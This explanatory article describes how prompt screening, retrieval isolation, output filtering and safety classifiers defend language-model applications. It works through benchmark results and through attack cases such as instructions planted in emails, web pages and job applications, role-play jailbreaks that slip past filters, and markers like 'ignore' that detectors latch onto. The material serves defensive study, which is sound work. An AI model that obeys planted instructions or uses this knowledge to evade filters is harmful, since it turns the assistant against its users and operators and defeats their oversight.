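# Prompt screening, retrieval isolation, output filtering and safety classifiers: how they protect generative AI and how repeated attacks and indirect injection weaken them

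## What are these controls, and why are they called probabilistic?

Most generative AI applications, including chatbots, email assistants and coding agents, run on a large language model, a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. Their developers put safeguards around the model because it may otherwise write dangerous material, disclose private data or follow instructions that a stranger planted in a web page. Four types of safeguard are common. Prompt screening checks text before the model acts on it, and blocks or flags what looks hostile. Retrieval isolation keeps fetched documents, web pages and tool results separate from trusted instructions and from data the user has no right to see. Output filtering checks what the model writes before it reaches a user or another system. Safety classifiers are models trained to score a text, or a whole exchange, for a defined kind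 of harm.

These safeguards lower the chance of a harmful result but do not rule it out, and the remaining risk worries the people who build such systems. On August 4, 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, published the third version of its list of the ten main risks in language-model applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners put prompt injection, which means planting hostile instructions in a model's input, at the top for the third year in a row, although recorded incidents were still relatively few.

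### The path of one request

Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to read recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. The user's message goes to the application, which is ordinary software, before it reaches the model. Prompt screening happens at this point and can stop the message, pass it on, or pass it on with a flag.

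The application then puts its own standing instructions, called the system prompt, in front of the message. The developer writes these in plain language to describe what the assistant is for and what it must refuse. Next the application fetches the emails. Many applications similarly fetch relevant documents for the model to draw on, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Retrieval isolation limits the search to material that this user may open, and it marks or separates the results so that the model treats them as text to read, not instructions to obey.

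The model now receives the system prompt, the message and the emails, and may write an answer or a tool call. A tool call is a line of structured text that names a function, such as "send email", and fills in the details. The application's code reads that line and carries it out, so a bad output becomes an action. A model that can call tools this way is an agent. OpenAI explains the defences of ChatGPT's agents using the older security terms source and sink. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the email example, the source is an incoming message and the sink is the ability to send mail.

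Output filters should check what the model sends to tools as well as what it sends to users, though products differ in what they cover. Google Cloud's adjustable content filters for its Gemini models check only responses, so a developer who also wants prompts checked has to add a separate screening service or a second model. After a tool call, the result usually goes back into the model's input and the model runs again. A single request can repeat this loop many times, and each round may bring in new text from outside.

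Developers use safety classifiers to check the model's input, its output or the whole conversation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs them over all untrusted content that enters the model's input in its browser product, including web pages. "Safety classifier" describes a type of tool, whereas "prompt screening" and "output filtering" describe where a check happens, so the categories overlap. A vendor's "prompt shield", for example, may be a safety classifier under another name.

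### One sequence of tokens

The parts of the request path are clearly separate in ordinary software, but not inside the model. Software splits the combined text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words coded as numbers, and the model uses the whole sequence to compute which token is likely to come next. The developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email are all in that sequence.

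*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how developers usually label the parts of the text a model reads. Tags mark who is speaking (system, user, the model itself or a tool), and each role carries a degree of authority. System prompts outrank user messages, and the model should treat tool output as information, not as instructions. But the tags are also tokens, and training only gives the model a tendency to respect them. No code outside the model enforces the difference. The paper also separates two reasons why a model might ignore a planted instruction, which look the same from the outside because both lead to a correct refusal. The model may register that the text came from a tool, in which case the wording hardly matters, or it may have met similar attacks in training, in which case an unfamiliar wording can get through.

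Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older flaw in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and a carelessly written application runs them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, compares the two in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning because in both cases data and instructions share a channel. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, accepts the resemblance but warns against the conclusion engineers tend to draw, that prompt injection can be fixed the same way. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that it never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. He prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component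 with privileges that someone without them can manipulate it into using, and says the flaw may never be completely fixed.

How would one measure the missing boundary? Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, propose a definition. Take a task *s*, a piece of data *d* and a short extra instruction *x*, the probe. Write *g*(*s*, *d*) for the distribution of outputs that model *g* produces when it receives *s* as instruction and *d* as data. The separation score is then

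sep(*g*) = E [ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

where D measures how different two distributions are, the plus sign joins two texts, and E averages over many triples of task, data and probe. The first term puts the probe in the data, where the model ought to leave it alone, and the second puts it in the instruction, where the model ought to carry it out. A model that merely glues its two inputs together receives *s*, *x*, *d* in the same order both times. Its outputs cannot differ, and its score is zero.

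Since nobody can compute these distributions in full, the same paper checks whether a particular word appears in the model's answer. One item asks the model to judge the sentiment of a passage about a failed product launch, and the passage ends with an unrelated question, the probe, about what a group of crows is called. If the answer contains "murder", the model has carried out the probe. Among cases where the word appears when the probe is in the instruction, the practical score measures how often it is absent when the probe is in the data.

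This can go wrong without an attacker. In another of Zverev and colleagues' examples, a simulated email client is asked to summarise a message, and its system prompt forbids it to answer requests found in emails. The message, a harmless note about a team event, asks its recipient to confirm receipt, and the model sends the confirmation. Some researchers are trying to build the boundary into the model's architecture, as in *ASIDE* (2025), but the controls described here protect models that lack it.

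### Who attacks, and who suffers

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce something its developer forbids. The person harmed is often outside the conversation, such as the eventual victim of a fraud or a weapon. Direct prompt injection also comes from the user, but it targets the application. The user types instructions that compete with the system prompt, perhaps to make the assistant reveal that prompt or misuse a tool connected to the company's database. The person or company operating the application is usually the one harmed. An attack can be both a jailbreak and a direct prompt injection, as when a user overrides the system prompt to obtain forbidden material.

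In indirect prompt injection, a third party writes instructions into a document, web page or email for a model to read while it is working for someone else. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. The recruiter is both the user and the victim. NIST notes more generally that in many cases the harm falls on the primary user. This matters for defence because a provider can suspend a persistent jailbreaker's account, but in an indirect attack the account belongs to an innocent person and the attacker may not have one.

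Sources use "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" inconsistently, so readers comparing published figures need to check what each author counts. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Ho's Microsoft article, *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks*, treats "direct prompt attack" and "jailbreak" as the same thing. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves "prompt injection" for attacks by a third party, which excludes direct attacks. The software developer Simon Willison was already complaining in March 2024 that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking (Willison, 2024).

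### Stopping a password, two ways

Microsoft (2025) divides its defences against indirect injection into two kinds. A probabilistic defence reduces the likelihood of an attack but may miss some instances. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail, even though the system around it contains a language model. In practice, a learned model makes the decision in a probabilistic defence, while a fixed rule in ordinary code makes it in a deterministic one.

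Suppose an assistant can access a file containing a password that the operator knows and that must not leave the system. The deterministic method uses a few lines of code to compare every outgoing text, including tool calls, with the stored password and block any text that contains it. The same text always gets the same decision, and the exact password never passes this check. The probabilistic method uses a second model to score how likely each outgoing text is to disclose a credential, and the application blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold.

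The second model can recognise a password written backwards or spelled out in words, both of which an exact comparison always lets through. But it can miss the plain password in an unusual setting, and it will occasionally block a harmless help page about choosing a good password. The fixed rule guarantees only that the exact string is blocked, so the password can still leak in another form. NIST notes that similar defences against the theft of system prompts, which search the output for a particular phrase or for runs of words that match the prompt, have yet to prove rigorous. A wider guarantee needs a rule that applies before the password reaches the model. If the application never shows the model the password, and ordinary code inserts it only when a tool logs in, the model has no copy to disclose in any form.

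The learned method is probabilistic for two reasons. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so an identical attack can fail once and succeed on the next try. A classifier may return the same score for the same text every time, but it still counts as probabilistic because its behaviour on new text is uncertain. Its developer can estimate what share of attacks it stops, but cannot list in advance the ones it will let through.

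Each of the four families can contain both kinds of component.

| Family | Learned component | Fixed component |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt screening | A model that scores the message for signs of attack | A list of forbidden phrases |
| Retrieval isolation | Markings that the model has a tendency to respect | A search limited to files the user may open |
| Output filtering | A second model that judges the draft | An exact match for a known secret |
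| Safety classifier | The score | The comparison of the score with a threshold |

The last row shows why a control's label must depend on the part that decides the outcome. Comparing a number with a threshold is a fixed rule, but the number comes from a learned model, so the control as a whole is probabilistic. Fixed rules can also be weak. David C advises being especially wary of phrase lists, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they exist, but said in July 2025 that detecting indirect injection deterministically was still an open research problem, so its guidance for developers recommends combining both kinds.

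### The basic measures

If a control works only some of the time, its users need to know how often. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is commonly calculated per attempt or per scenario. The rate per attempt is the share of all attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The rate per scenario is the share of test situations (one mailbox with one task, say) in which at least one attempt achieves it. Suppose there are ten scenarios with a hundred attempts in each, and twenty attempts succeed in total. The rate per attempt is 2 per cent, but the rate per scenario is 10 per cent if all twenty successes were in one scenario and 100 per cent if there were two in each. A published percentage is therefore hard to interpret without its denominator. Anthropic, for example, allows its internal test attacker 100 attempts per environment and reports the share of attacks that succeed,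 which is a rate per attempt.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that a control flags. At a rate of one in a thousand, a service with a million harmless messages a day would flag a thousand of them. This rate needs to be read alongside the attack success rate, because a filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. What the two rates mean in practice depends on where the operator sets the threshold and how rare real attacks are.

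A success rate also depends on who is attacking. A static test replays a fixed list of known attacks. It is easy to run and repeat, so it works well for comparing this month's version of a filter with last month's. An adaptive attacker watches how the defence responds and changes the attack accordingly. Microsoft, writing about its Copilot assistant, describes such an attacker as someone who keeps altering the prompt after a failure, in search of a weakness. The attacker may be a person or a program. The number of attempts allowed also affects the result, since an attacker who gives up after ten tries is an easier test than one who can make ten thousand. Even careful red-teaming, the authorised attempt to break a system to find its weaknesses, tests the system at one moment and with a limited number of attempts. NIST cautions that current evaluations may understate what an attacker with more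 time, more resources or better luck could find.

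## How do prompt screening and output filtering decide what to block?

Developers usually arrange prompt screening as a series of checks, starting with those that need the least computation. Ordinary code cleans up the text, then searches it for forbidden patterns. A small trained model scores the text, and a large language model may then evaluate it. Few applications run all four stages, and many products combine stages. *AgentGuardian* (2026) describes LLM Guard, a toolkit from the security company Protect AI, as a combination of rule plug-ins and learned detectors.

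### Tidying the text and matching patterns

Normalisation puts text into a standard form so that an attacker cannot defeat the later checks with a simple disguise. Code removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets and decodes common computer encodings. This takes little computing time, but it only undoes disguises that a programmer has anticipated. It can also damage harmless text, since replacing look-alike letters may garble a message in Russian.

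*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent benchmark of 33 guard systems, disguised the same requests in many ways. When the requests were written in large letters drawn with punctuation marks, 17 of the 19 systems tested caught fewer than half of them, and the median system caught 11.6 per cent. The two systems that did better also flagged most harmless prompts drawn in the same way.

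Pattern rules search the tidied text for particular words or phrases. They are fast, and an operator can always see why a rule was triggered and can add a new one within minutes of learning about an attack. But they miss reworded attacks, and broad rules also block harmless requests, such as a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning.

### Small detectors and their shortcuts

Small detectors are language models trained to classify text rather than write it. Examples include Meta's PromptGuard, Protect AI's detector and PIGuard, originally called InjecGuard. The detector splits a message into tokens, computes a numerical summary of the whole text, and turns the summary into a probability that the text is an attack.

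In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) trained DeBERTa, a compact general-purpose model, to detect prompt injections. They used 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, mostly from public collections. Those collections contained few attacks in formats such as spreadsheets, so Li and Liu had another model write 435 more examples in 17 formats.

Training of this sort tends to produce shortcuts. The word "ignore" is so common in attacks that a detector may treat the word itself as proof. Li and Liu built a test called NotInject to measure this fault. It contains 339 harmless sentences, each with one, two or three trigger words. To find candidate words, they ranked every word by frequency in a harmless collection and in a collection of attacks, and computed

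Δ*r*(*w*) = *R*<sub>b</sub>(*w*) − *R*<sub>m</sub>(*w*)

where *R*<sub>b</sub>(*w*) is the rank of word *w* in the harmless collection and *R*<sub>m</sub>(*w*) its rank among the attacks. A word that ranks 5,000th in ordinary text but 50th in attacks would have a difference of 4,950, which makes it a likely trigger. A language model and three human reviewers then removed words that had no real connection with attacks.

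| System, as tested in 2024 | Trigger-word sentences correctly passed | Other harmless text correctly passed | Attacks caught | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% | 15 ms |
| Protect AI v2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% | 16 ms |
| Lakera Guard (commercial service) | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% | 710 ms |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% | 15 ms |
| GPT-4o as judge | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% | 7,907 ms |

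PromptGuard scored 97 per cent, but it also flagged nearly three quarters of ordinary harmless text and almost every sentence with a trigger word. Meta has since released Prompt Guard 2.

Li and Liu's remedy starts by feeding the trained detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so each one that the detector flags reveals a bias. They then had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences using the flagged tokens, added these to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. The extra attack formats had previously raised the share of attacks caught from 70 to 76 per cent, but had lowered the share of harmless trigger-word sentences passed from 75 to 64 per cent. Retraining raised the share of these sentences passed to 87 per cent while the share of attacks caught stayed about the same, at 77 per cent, so the detector had become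 better at telling attacks from harmless text.

Trigger words still cause false positives in newer models. In September 2026, *Safety Reconstructed* tested several of them on NotInject. The false positive rate of Granite, a guard model from IBM, rose from 1.8 per cent on sentences with one trigger word to 10.6 per cent on those with three. The rate for Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from zero to 3.5 per cent.

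A detector that relies on hostile wording will also miss hostile requests that lack it. When Waibl and colleagues placed a harmful question among harmless ones, PIGuard and both versions of Prompt Guard 2 caught fewer than 7 per cent of the prompts. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested LLM Guard on a set that mixes real attacks with harmless prompts in alarming language. LLM Guard caught no attacks when the threshold was set so that 1 per cent of harmless prompts were flagged, and 0.3 per cent of attacks when 5 per cent were.

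Small detectors are appealing because they are fast, but published timings do not carry over from one test to another. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that the same detector took 14.3 milliseconds with one server configuration and 32.75 with another.

### A second language model as judge

An operator can ask a general-purpose language model whether the text is harmful instead of training a detector. The policy is then a few sentences of plain language that anyone can edit. Google Cloud suggests using a fast, inexpensive Gemini model for this and lists the extra cost and delay as drawbacks.

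Screening can add considerable delay and cost. In the jailbreak and injection tests by Waibl and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took 1.25 seconds per prompt and cost about $1.05 per thousand prompts. The smallest Prompt Guard 2 model cost about two cents per thousand. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download and run, cost 14 cents per thousand but took almost 2.5 seconds per prompt through the service they used.

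Accuracy also depends on how the question is worded, and the best wording varies by model. GPT-5.2 classified 93.9 per cent of test prompts correctly when asked in three short sentences and 86.1 per cent when given a longer policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with the longer policy, classifying 84.5 per cent correctly, compared with 74.5 per cent with the short wording.

A judge often misses an attack because the question it is given does not cover that kind of attack. Waibl and colleagues asked every general-purpose model about harm, and none caught more than 69.2 per cent of prompt injections, many of which contain nothing obviously harmful. They acknowledge that asking about injection might narrow the gap. The judge is also open to injection, like the model it protects, so an attacker can write text aimed at it.

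A separate screening call may still help, even if it goes to the same model. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of instructions planted in web pages, tested fifteen models both at detecting attacks and at carrying out tasks. In 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, it flagged the page as an attack when asked about it separately. But false alarms were frequent. Even Claude Opus 5.5, which had the lowest rate of the frontier models tested, flagged 3.8 to 4.8 per cent of harmless pages.

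### Where to set the threshold

Detectors give each message a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which to block it. In an illustrative example, a service receives 1,000,000 requests, 1,000 of them hostile, and its screen can run at either of two thresholds.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hostile requests caught | 95% | 80% |
| Share of harmless requests flagged | 1% | 0.1% |
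| Hostile requests caught | 950 | 800 |
| Hostile requests missed | 50 | 200 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8.7% | 44.5% |

At the low threshold more than nine flags in ten are wrong, even though the screen is right about 99 per cent of harmless requests. There are 999 harmless requests for every hostile one, so a small error rate on the large group outweighs a high success rate on the small one. In general, if *p* is the share of traffic that is hostile, *t* the share of hostile requests caught and *f* the false positive rate, then

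share of flags that are right = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The high threshold wrongly flags about 9,000 fewer harmless requests, but it misses 200 attacks instead of 50. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed attack does and what happens to flagged requests. The low threshold's 9,990 false alarms may be intolerable if flagged requests are refused, but acceptable if they are only sent to a slower judge. At the GPT-5.2 price above, judging all million requests would cost about $1,050, while judging only the 10,940 flagged ones would cost about $11.50, but the judge would then never receive the 50 attacks that the screen missed.

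Vendors offer this choice as named settings. Google's content filters can block text rated low risk and above, medium and above, or only high. The labels can be confusing because on many platforms "low" is the strictest setting, meaning a low tolerance for risk.

Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model with three labels: safe, unsafe and controversial. Strict mode counts controversial text as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. For the largest version, switching from strict to loose lowered the F1 score from 91.4 to 76.0 on one public set of prompts and raised it from 68.8 to 81.3 on another. F1 combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flags that are right. The people who labelled the two sets used different standards for what counts as unsafe, so no single threshold could suit both.

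Low false positive rates are also hard to establish. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that its larger detectors raised no false alarms on 125 harmless prompts, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the false positive rate extends to 2.9 per cent. In the example above, that would mean up to 29,000 false alarms. By the same calculation, a tester would need about 3,700 harmless prompts without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, and the result would hold only for traffic that resembles the test. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) notes that developers who report rates under 1 per cent often test on data from the same source as the training data, which almost guarantees a good result.

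### What output filters check

The simplest output filter compares the model's output with a list of known secrets. This takes almost no compute, and no wording of the prompt can change how the comparison works. In tests reported in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), such a filter let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. However, it misses any secret that the operator forgot to list or that the model writes in another form.

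Filters have to look for personal data by pattern rather than from a list, because the operator does not know in advance whose data might appear. Payment card numbers are easy to match because they have a limited range of lengths and code can check the last digit against the others. Names and home addresses have no such structure, so filters need learned detectors or large dictionaries to find them. Google's data-loss service can delete what it finds, mask part of it or replace it with a placeholder, so the user still receives the rest of the answer. Google warns that the service adds delay and can block too much. For instance, an order number in a similar format may be mistaken for a card number.

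Links and images need separate rules because they can carry data out of the system even if nobody reads the output. Many chat applications display the model's text as a formatted page. If the text contains an image's address, the user's browser requests the image as soon as the page appears, without a click. Whoever runs the server receives the full address, including any private data the model has written into it. A filter in ordinary code can remove images from all but a few approved servers and show other links as plain text. This rule is deterministic and takes little computation, but it breaks some useful links. It also fails if an approved server forwards requests to untrusted parties or if the application supports a kind of link the rule doesn't cover.

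Semantic classifiers assess the meaning of text, which none of these rules can do. AWS Labs' *Output Safety and Content Filtering* describes this as one model evaluating what another has written. The classifier receives the answer, often with the question, and scores it for categories such as violence or self-harm. Some model developers build classifiers for their own products, as Anthropic did with Constitutional Classifiers, while other classifiers are available for anyone to install.

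Installable filters vary widely in how many harmful answers they catch. Waibl and colleagues tested filters on 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless answers. The largest Qwen3Guard, in strict mode, caught 95.8 per cent of the harmful answers and flagged none of the harmless ones, taking 0.13 seconds per answer. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 82.3 per cent, OpenAI's free moderation service 69.9 per cent, and the smallest version of Google's ShieldGemma only 18 per cent.

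However, Waibl and colleagues deliberately used clear-cut content-moderation tests that left out borderline material. On prompts from the benchmark *TRACE* (August 2026), a PolyGuard model wrongly flagged 9.1 per cent of safe ones, while the two PolyGuard models in Waibl and colleagues' prompt test flagged 0.3 per cent. The ShieldGemma results are harder to reconcile. *TRACE* found that ShieldGemma models blocked large amounts of safe content and made far more false alarms than misses, whereas Waibl and colleagues found the reverse for the smallest version. Differences in model size, threshold or policy wording could explain the gap, so an operator would need to check these before relying on either result.

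### Checking text as it streams

Chat applications usually show an answer while the model is still writing it, so users may read a harmful passage before the filter has enough text to judge it. Holding back the whole answer until the filter has checked it avoids this problem but makes users wait.

*SentGuard* (2026) compares three arrangements for a classifier that checks one sentence-sized chunk at a time. Let *D* be the time for one check, *M* the number of chunks, *N* the number of tokens in the answer, *v* the model's writing speed in tokens per second, and *T* = *N*/*v* the time it takes to write the answer. A single check at the end gives a total time of *T* + *D*. Stopping after every chunk until the classifier has finished gives *T* + *MD*. If the model keeps writing the next chunk while the classifier checks the last one, the total is

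*T* + (*M* − 1)Δ + *D*, where Δ = max(0, *D* − (*N*/*M*)/*v*)

Here Δ is the extra wait when checking a chunk takes longer than writing the next one. In *SentGuard*'s data, the average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and one check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing to check each chunk therefore adds 576 milliseconds. Checking each chunk while the model writes the next adds only 36 milliseconds at 50 tokens per second, because a ten-token chunk takes 200 milliseconds to write. At 400 tokens per second, a chunk takes 25 milliseconds, so the classifier falls behind and the added delay grows to about 200 milliseconds. Each chunk stays hidden until its check is complete.

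Alibaba's streaming version of Qwen3Guard checks every token. To find where the harm begins in each harmful training answer, the developers cut the answer after successive tokens and had several models continue it. They marked a token as the start if at least 85 per cent of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a separate judge also rated the text up to that point unsafe. In use, the system flags an answer only when two tokens in a row look bad, so a single odd score doesn't cut off a harmless reply.

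The streaming version is about two points less accurate on average, according to its developers, because it decides without seeing the rest of the answer. A late alarm is also worse in streaming than in a full-text check, because the user has already read the passage. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) therefore classes each alarm as on time, late or missed, depending on where the unsafe text begins, a distinction that an average accuracy score would not show. Tool calls do not have this problem, since the application can wait for the complete call before carrying it out.

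### Are outputs easier to check than inputs?

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* makes a strong argument for putting effort into outputs. An attacker can phrase a request in endless ways, but if the operator wants to protect ten passwords, there are only ten strings to look for. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) gives the formal version. Let *M*(*p*) be the model's answer to prompt *p*. Let *J*(*y*) be 1 if a text *y* leaks something forbidden and 0 if it does not, and let *s*<sub>0</sub> be a fixed safe reply, such as an apology. The filtered system returns

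*M*<sub>filter</sub>(*p*) = *s*<sub>0</sub> if *J*(*M*(*p*)) = 1, and *M*(*p*) otherwise

The text that leaves the system has *J* = 0 for every prompt. The proof holds however clever the attacker is, because the attacker controls only *p*. It assumes that *J* is exact, that the safe reply is in fact safe, and that every output passes through the filter.

The first condition fails most often. Code can test exactly whether a password appears in an answer, but not whether the answer encodes the password in a form that a user could decode. Paraphrase makes detection even harder when the secret is a fact rather than a string. A company's plan to buy a competitor has no fixed wording, so there is no finite list of phrases to check for.

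*LLM Censorship* (2023) extends the objection to any filter that judges answers one at a time. A user can combine several permitted answers into something forbidden, or have the model transform a text in a way that the user can reverse but the filter cannot. Some systems may escape this problem, according to the paper, but they would probably restrict the model severely.

Nobody can list every text that would help someone commit fraud or build a weapon, so for open-ended harms like these, *J* has to be a trained classifier. The formula still works, but its guarantee now covers only what the classifier recognises, so any harmful answers it misses get through.

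When the list of permitted outputs is finite, a filter can block everything else. If an application only needs the model to choose one of five departments for a customer's letter, code can reject every other answer, so the model cannot leak a password in its answer. It can still choose the wrong department. Similarly, limiting a recruiter's model to "approve" or "reject" stops it from leaking data, but a hidden instruction can still change the decision.

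Some evidence also suggests that answers are easier to judge than questions, even without a list. Someone who asks how a poison works may be a student or a murderer, but the answer shows what information they would get. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found that public test sets disagree more about prompts than about answers. Qwen3Guard's developers suggest that some labellers allow a borderline prompt because they expect a safe reply, while others prefer to block the prompt itself. In Waibl and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 64.6 per cent of harmful prompts and 92.1 per cent of harmful answers. However, the leading systems scored about the same on both, and OpenAI's moderation service did slightly worse on answers. A single uncensored model wrote all the harmful answers, so they may also have been more blatant than those a protected model would produce.

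### Commercial products on fixed prompts

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compared the built-in guardrails of three large, unnamed cloud platforms. Unit 42 is the threat-research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products for protecting AI systems and so benefits when the platforms' own protection looks incomplete. The team finished testing before March 10, 2025. It switched on every relevant filter at the strictest setting and used the same language model on all three platforms, so that any differences in the results would come from the filters.

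The test used 1,000 harmless prompts, including mathematics questions and requests to review code, and 123 jailbreaks from a public benchmark. Human evaluators had already confirmed that each jailbreak could work. Unit 42 ran the jailbreaks once with only the input filters on and once with only the output filters on.

| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts blocked at input (of 1,000) | 1 (0.1%) | 6 (0.6%) | 131 (13.1%) |
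| Jailbreaks blocked at input (of 123) | 65 (53%) | 112 (91%) | 114 (93%) |
| Harmless answers blocked at output (of 1,000) | 0 | 2 (0.2%) | 0 |
| Harmful answers blocked at output (of 14) | 9 (64%) | 13 (93%) | 8 (57%) |

Platform 3 caught two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but raised 125 more false alarms. Mathematics questions accounted for 95 of Platform 3's 131 false alarms. Most of the jailbreaks that got past the input filters used role play. Unit 42 counts 65 jailbreaks blocked and 51 missed for Platform 1, which leaves seven unaccounted for. If the filter blocked those seven, its block rate would be 59 per cent.

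The output filters were tested on only 14 harmful answers, because the language model refused the other 109 of the 123 jailbreaks. Each answer shifts a platform's detection rate by seven percentage points, so Platform 2's lead over the others is suggestive at best. The filters also raised few false alarms, largely because the model's answers to harmless prompts contained little that could trigger them.

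The benchmark by Waibl and colleagues, from June 2026 with later revisions, is newer and much larger, and no guardrail vendor is among its authors. They used 19,049 prompts from four collections for jailbreaks and 2,228 prompts from two collections for prompt injection. Values marked "about" are midpoints of their published confidence intervals.

| System | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts flagged, jailbreak test | Injections caught | Harmless prompts flagged, injection test |
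|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| PIGuard | 72.7% | 58.5% | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | about 52% | about 31% | about 58% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge | 90.5% | 15.9% | about 66% | about 2% |
| gpt-oss-120b as judge | 88.2% | 14.7% | 69.2% | 2.6% |

The very high false positive rates in the jailbreak test partly reflect how Waibl and colleagues define a harmless prompt. They classify prompts by intent, so many of the test's harmless prompts are innocent requests inside the kind of wrapper that jailbreakers use. An operator who wants to block all such wrappers would count many of these false positives as correct. Even so, the test shows the same reliance on surface form that Li and Liu found in 2024. General-purpose judges do better here because they can assess the request separately from its wrapper, but they are slower and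 usually cost more.

PIGuard's injection result is impressive for such a small model. However, both injection collections are public and date from 2023 and 2024, so detectors may have been trained on some of the same material. Azure's text-analysis service, which was not in the jailbreak test, caught 52.9 per cent of plainly harmful prompts in a single run that Waibl and colleagues regard as indicative only.

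Large cloud services charge so little for filtering that errors may matter more than fees. *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by the consultancy Wavestone, lists prices per million characters of $0.15 for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and $0.38 for Azure Content Safety. Google charges $0.10 per million tokens for Model Armor, or about $0.025 per million characters of English text, at roughly four characters per token. Wavestone also found that higher sensitivity caught more malicious prompts but blocked more harmless ones.

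Unit 42 and Waibl and colleagues both sent fixed, single messages, so neither test included long conversations or attackers who rewrite a prompt after it is blocked. Researchers who adapted their attacks have got past several of the detectors named here.

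## How does retrieval isolation keep a document from acting as an instruction?

Retrieval isolation controls which documents reach the model and how much authority they have, whereas prompt screening and output filtering check text and either block it or let it through. Ordinary code can keep users from data they aren't allowed to see, but whether a document acts as an instruction depends largely on how the model was trained.

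### Access filters on the document store

A retrieval system usually splits documents into passages and stores each one with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It embeds the user's question the same way and returns the passages with the most similar embeddings. Similarity doesn't depend on the user's permissions, so a question about directors' pay will match the payroll file whoever asks it.

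An access filter limits each search to documents the user may open. When the application stores a document, it also stores a list of the people or groups allowed to open it. At each search, code looks up the user's groups and excludes passages from any document whose list includes neither the user nor one of those groups. If only the personnel department may open the payroll file and a salesperson asks what the directors earn, the search skips that file and may return a public page on pay policy instead.

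The filter is deterministic because it only compares identifiers, so no wording of the question can bring a forbidden passage into the model's input.

This guarantee depends on accurate permission data. If the store copies permissions once a night, an employee who loses access at noon can still search the files until the next copy. A summary of the payroll file may lack the original's restrictions. An application could also search with an account that can open everything and use the system prompt to tell the model what to withhold from the user. Protection would then depend on the model's learned tendency to follow instructions instead of a fixed rule. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, attribute a reported hijacking of Microsoft Copilot to poor access control in retrieval.

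Access filters do little to stop a document from steering the model. A stranger's email sits in the user's own mailbox, so the filters let it through. They do limit the damage, because an assistant that follows the email's instructions can retrieve only what the user is allowed to open.

### Marking untrusted text

The simplest way to separate a document from instructions is to put delimiters, or boundary markers, around it and tell the model not to obey anything between them. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this at Microsoft, along with two stronger methods, in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. They call all three methods spotlighting because each makes it easier for the model to tell where the text came from. Datamarking puts a special character between words throughout the document. Encoding converts the document into a standard code such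 as base64, which capable models can read directly. In each case, the system prompt explains the mark and forbids the model to take instructions from the marked text.

| Method | Attack success rate per document (GPT-3.5 Turbo, summarising) |
|---|---|
| No defence | about 50–60% |
| Warning in the system prompt only | almost unchanged |
| Delimiters | about half the undefended rate |
| Datamarking | 3.1% |
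| Encoding | 0.0% |

These figures come from testing the June 2023 version of the model on 1,000 synthetic documents, all containing variations of the same instruction to abandon the task and reply with a single keyword. Hines and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the keyword entirely replaced the summary. Spotlighting later proved much weaker against attackers who adapted to it.

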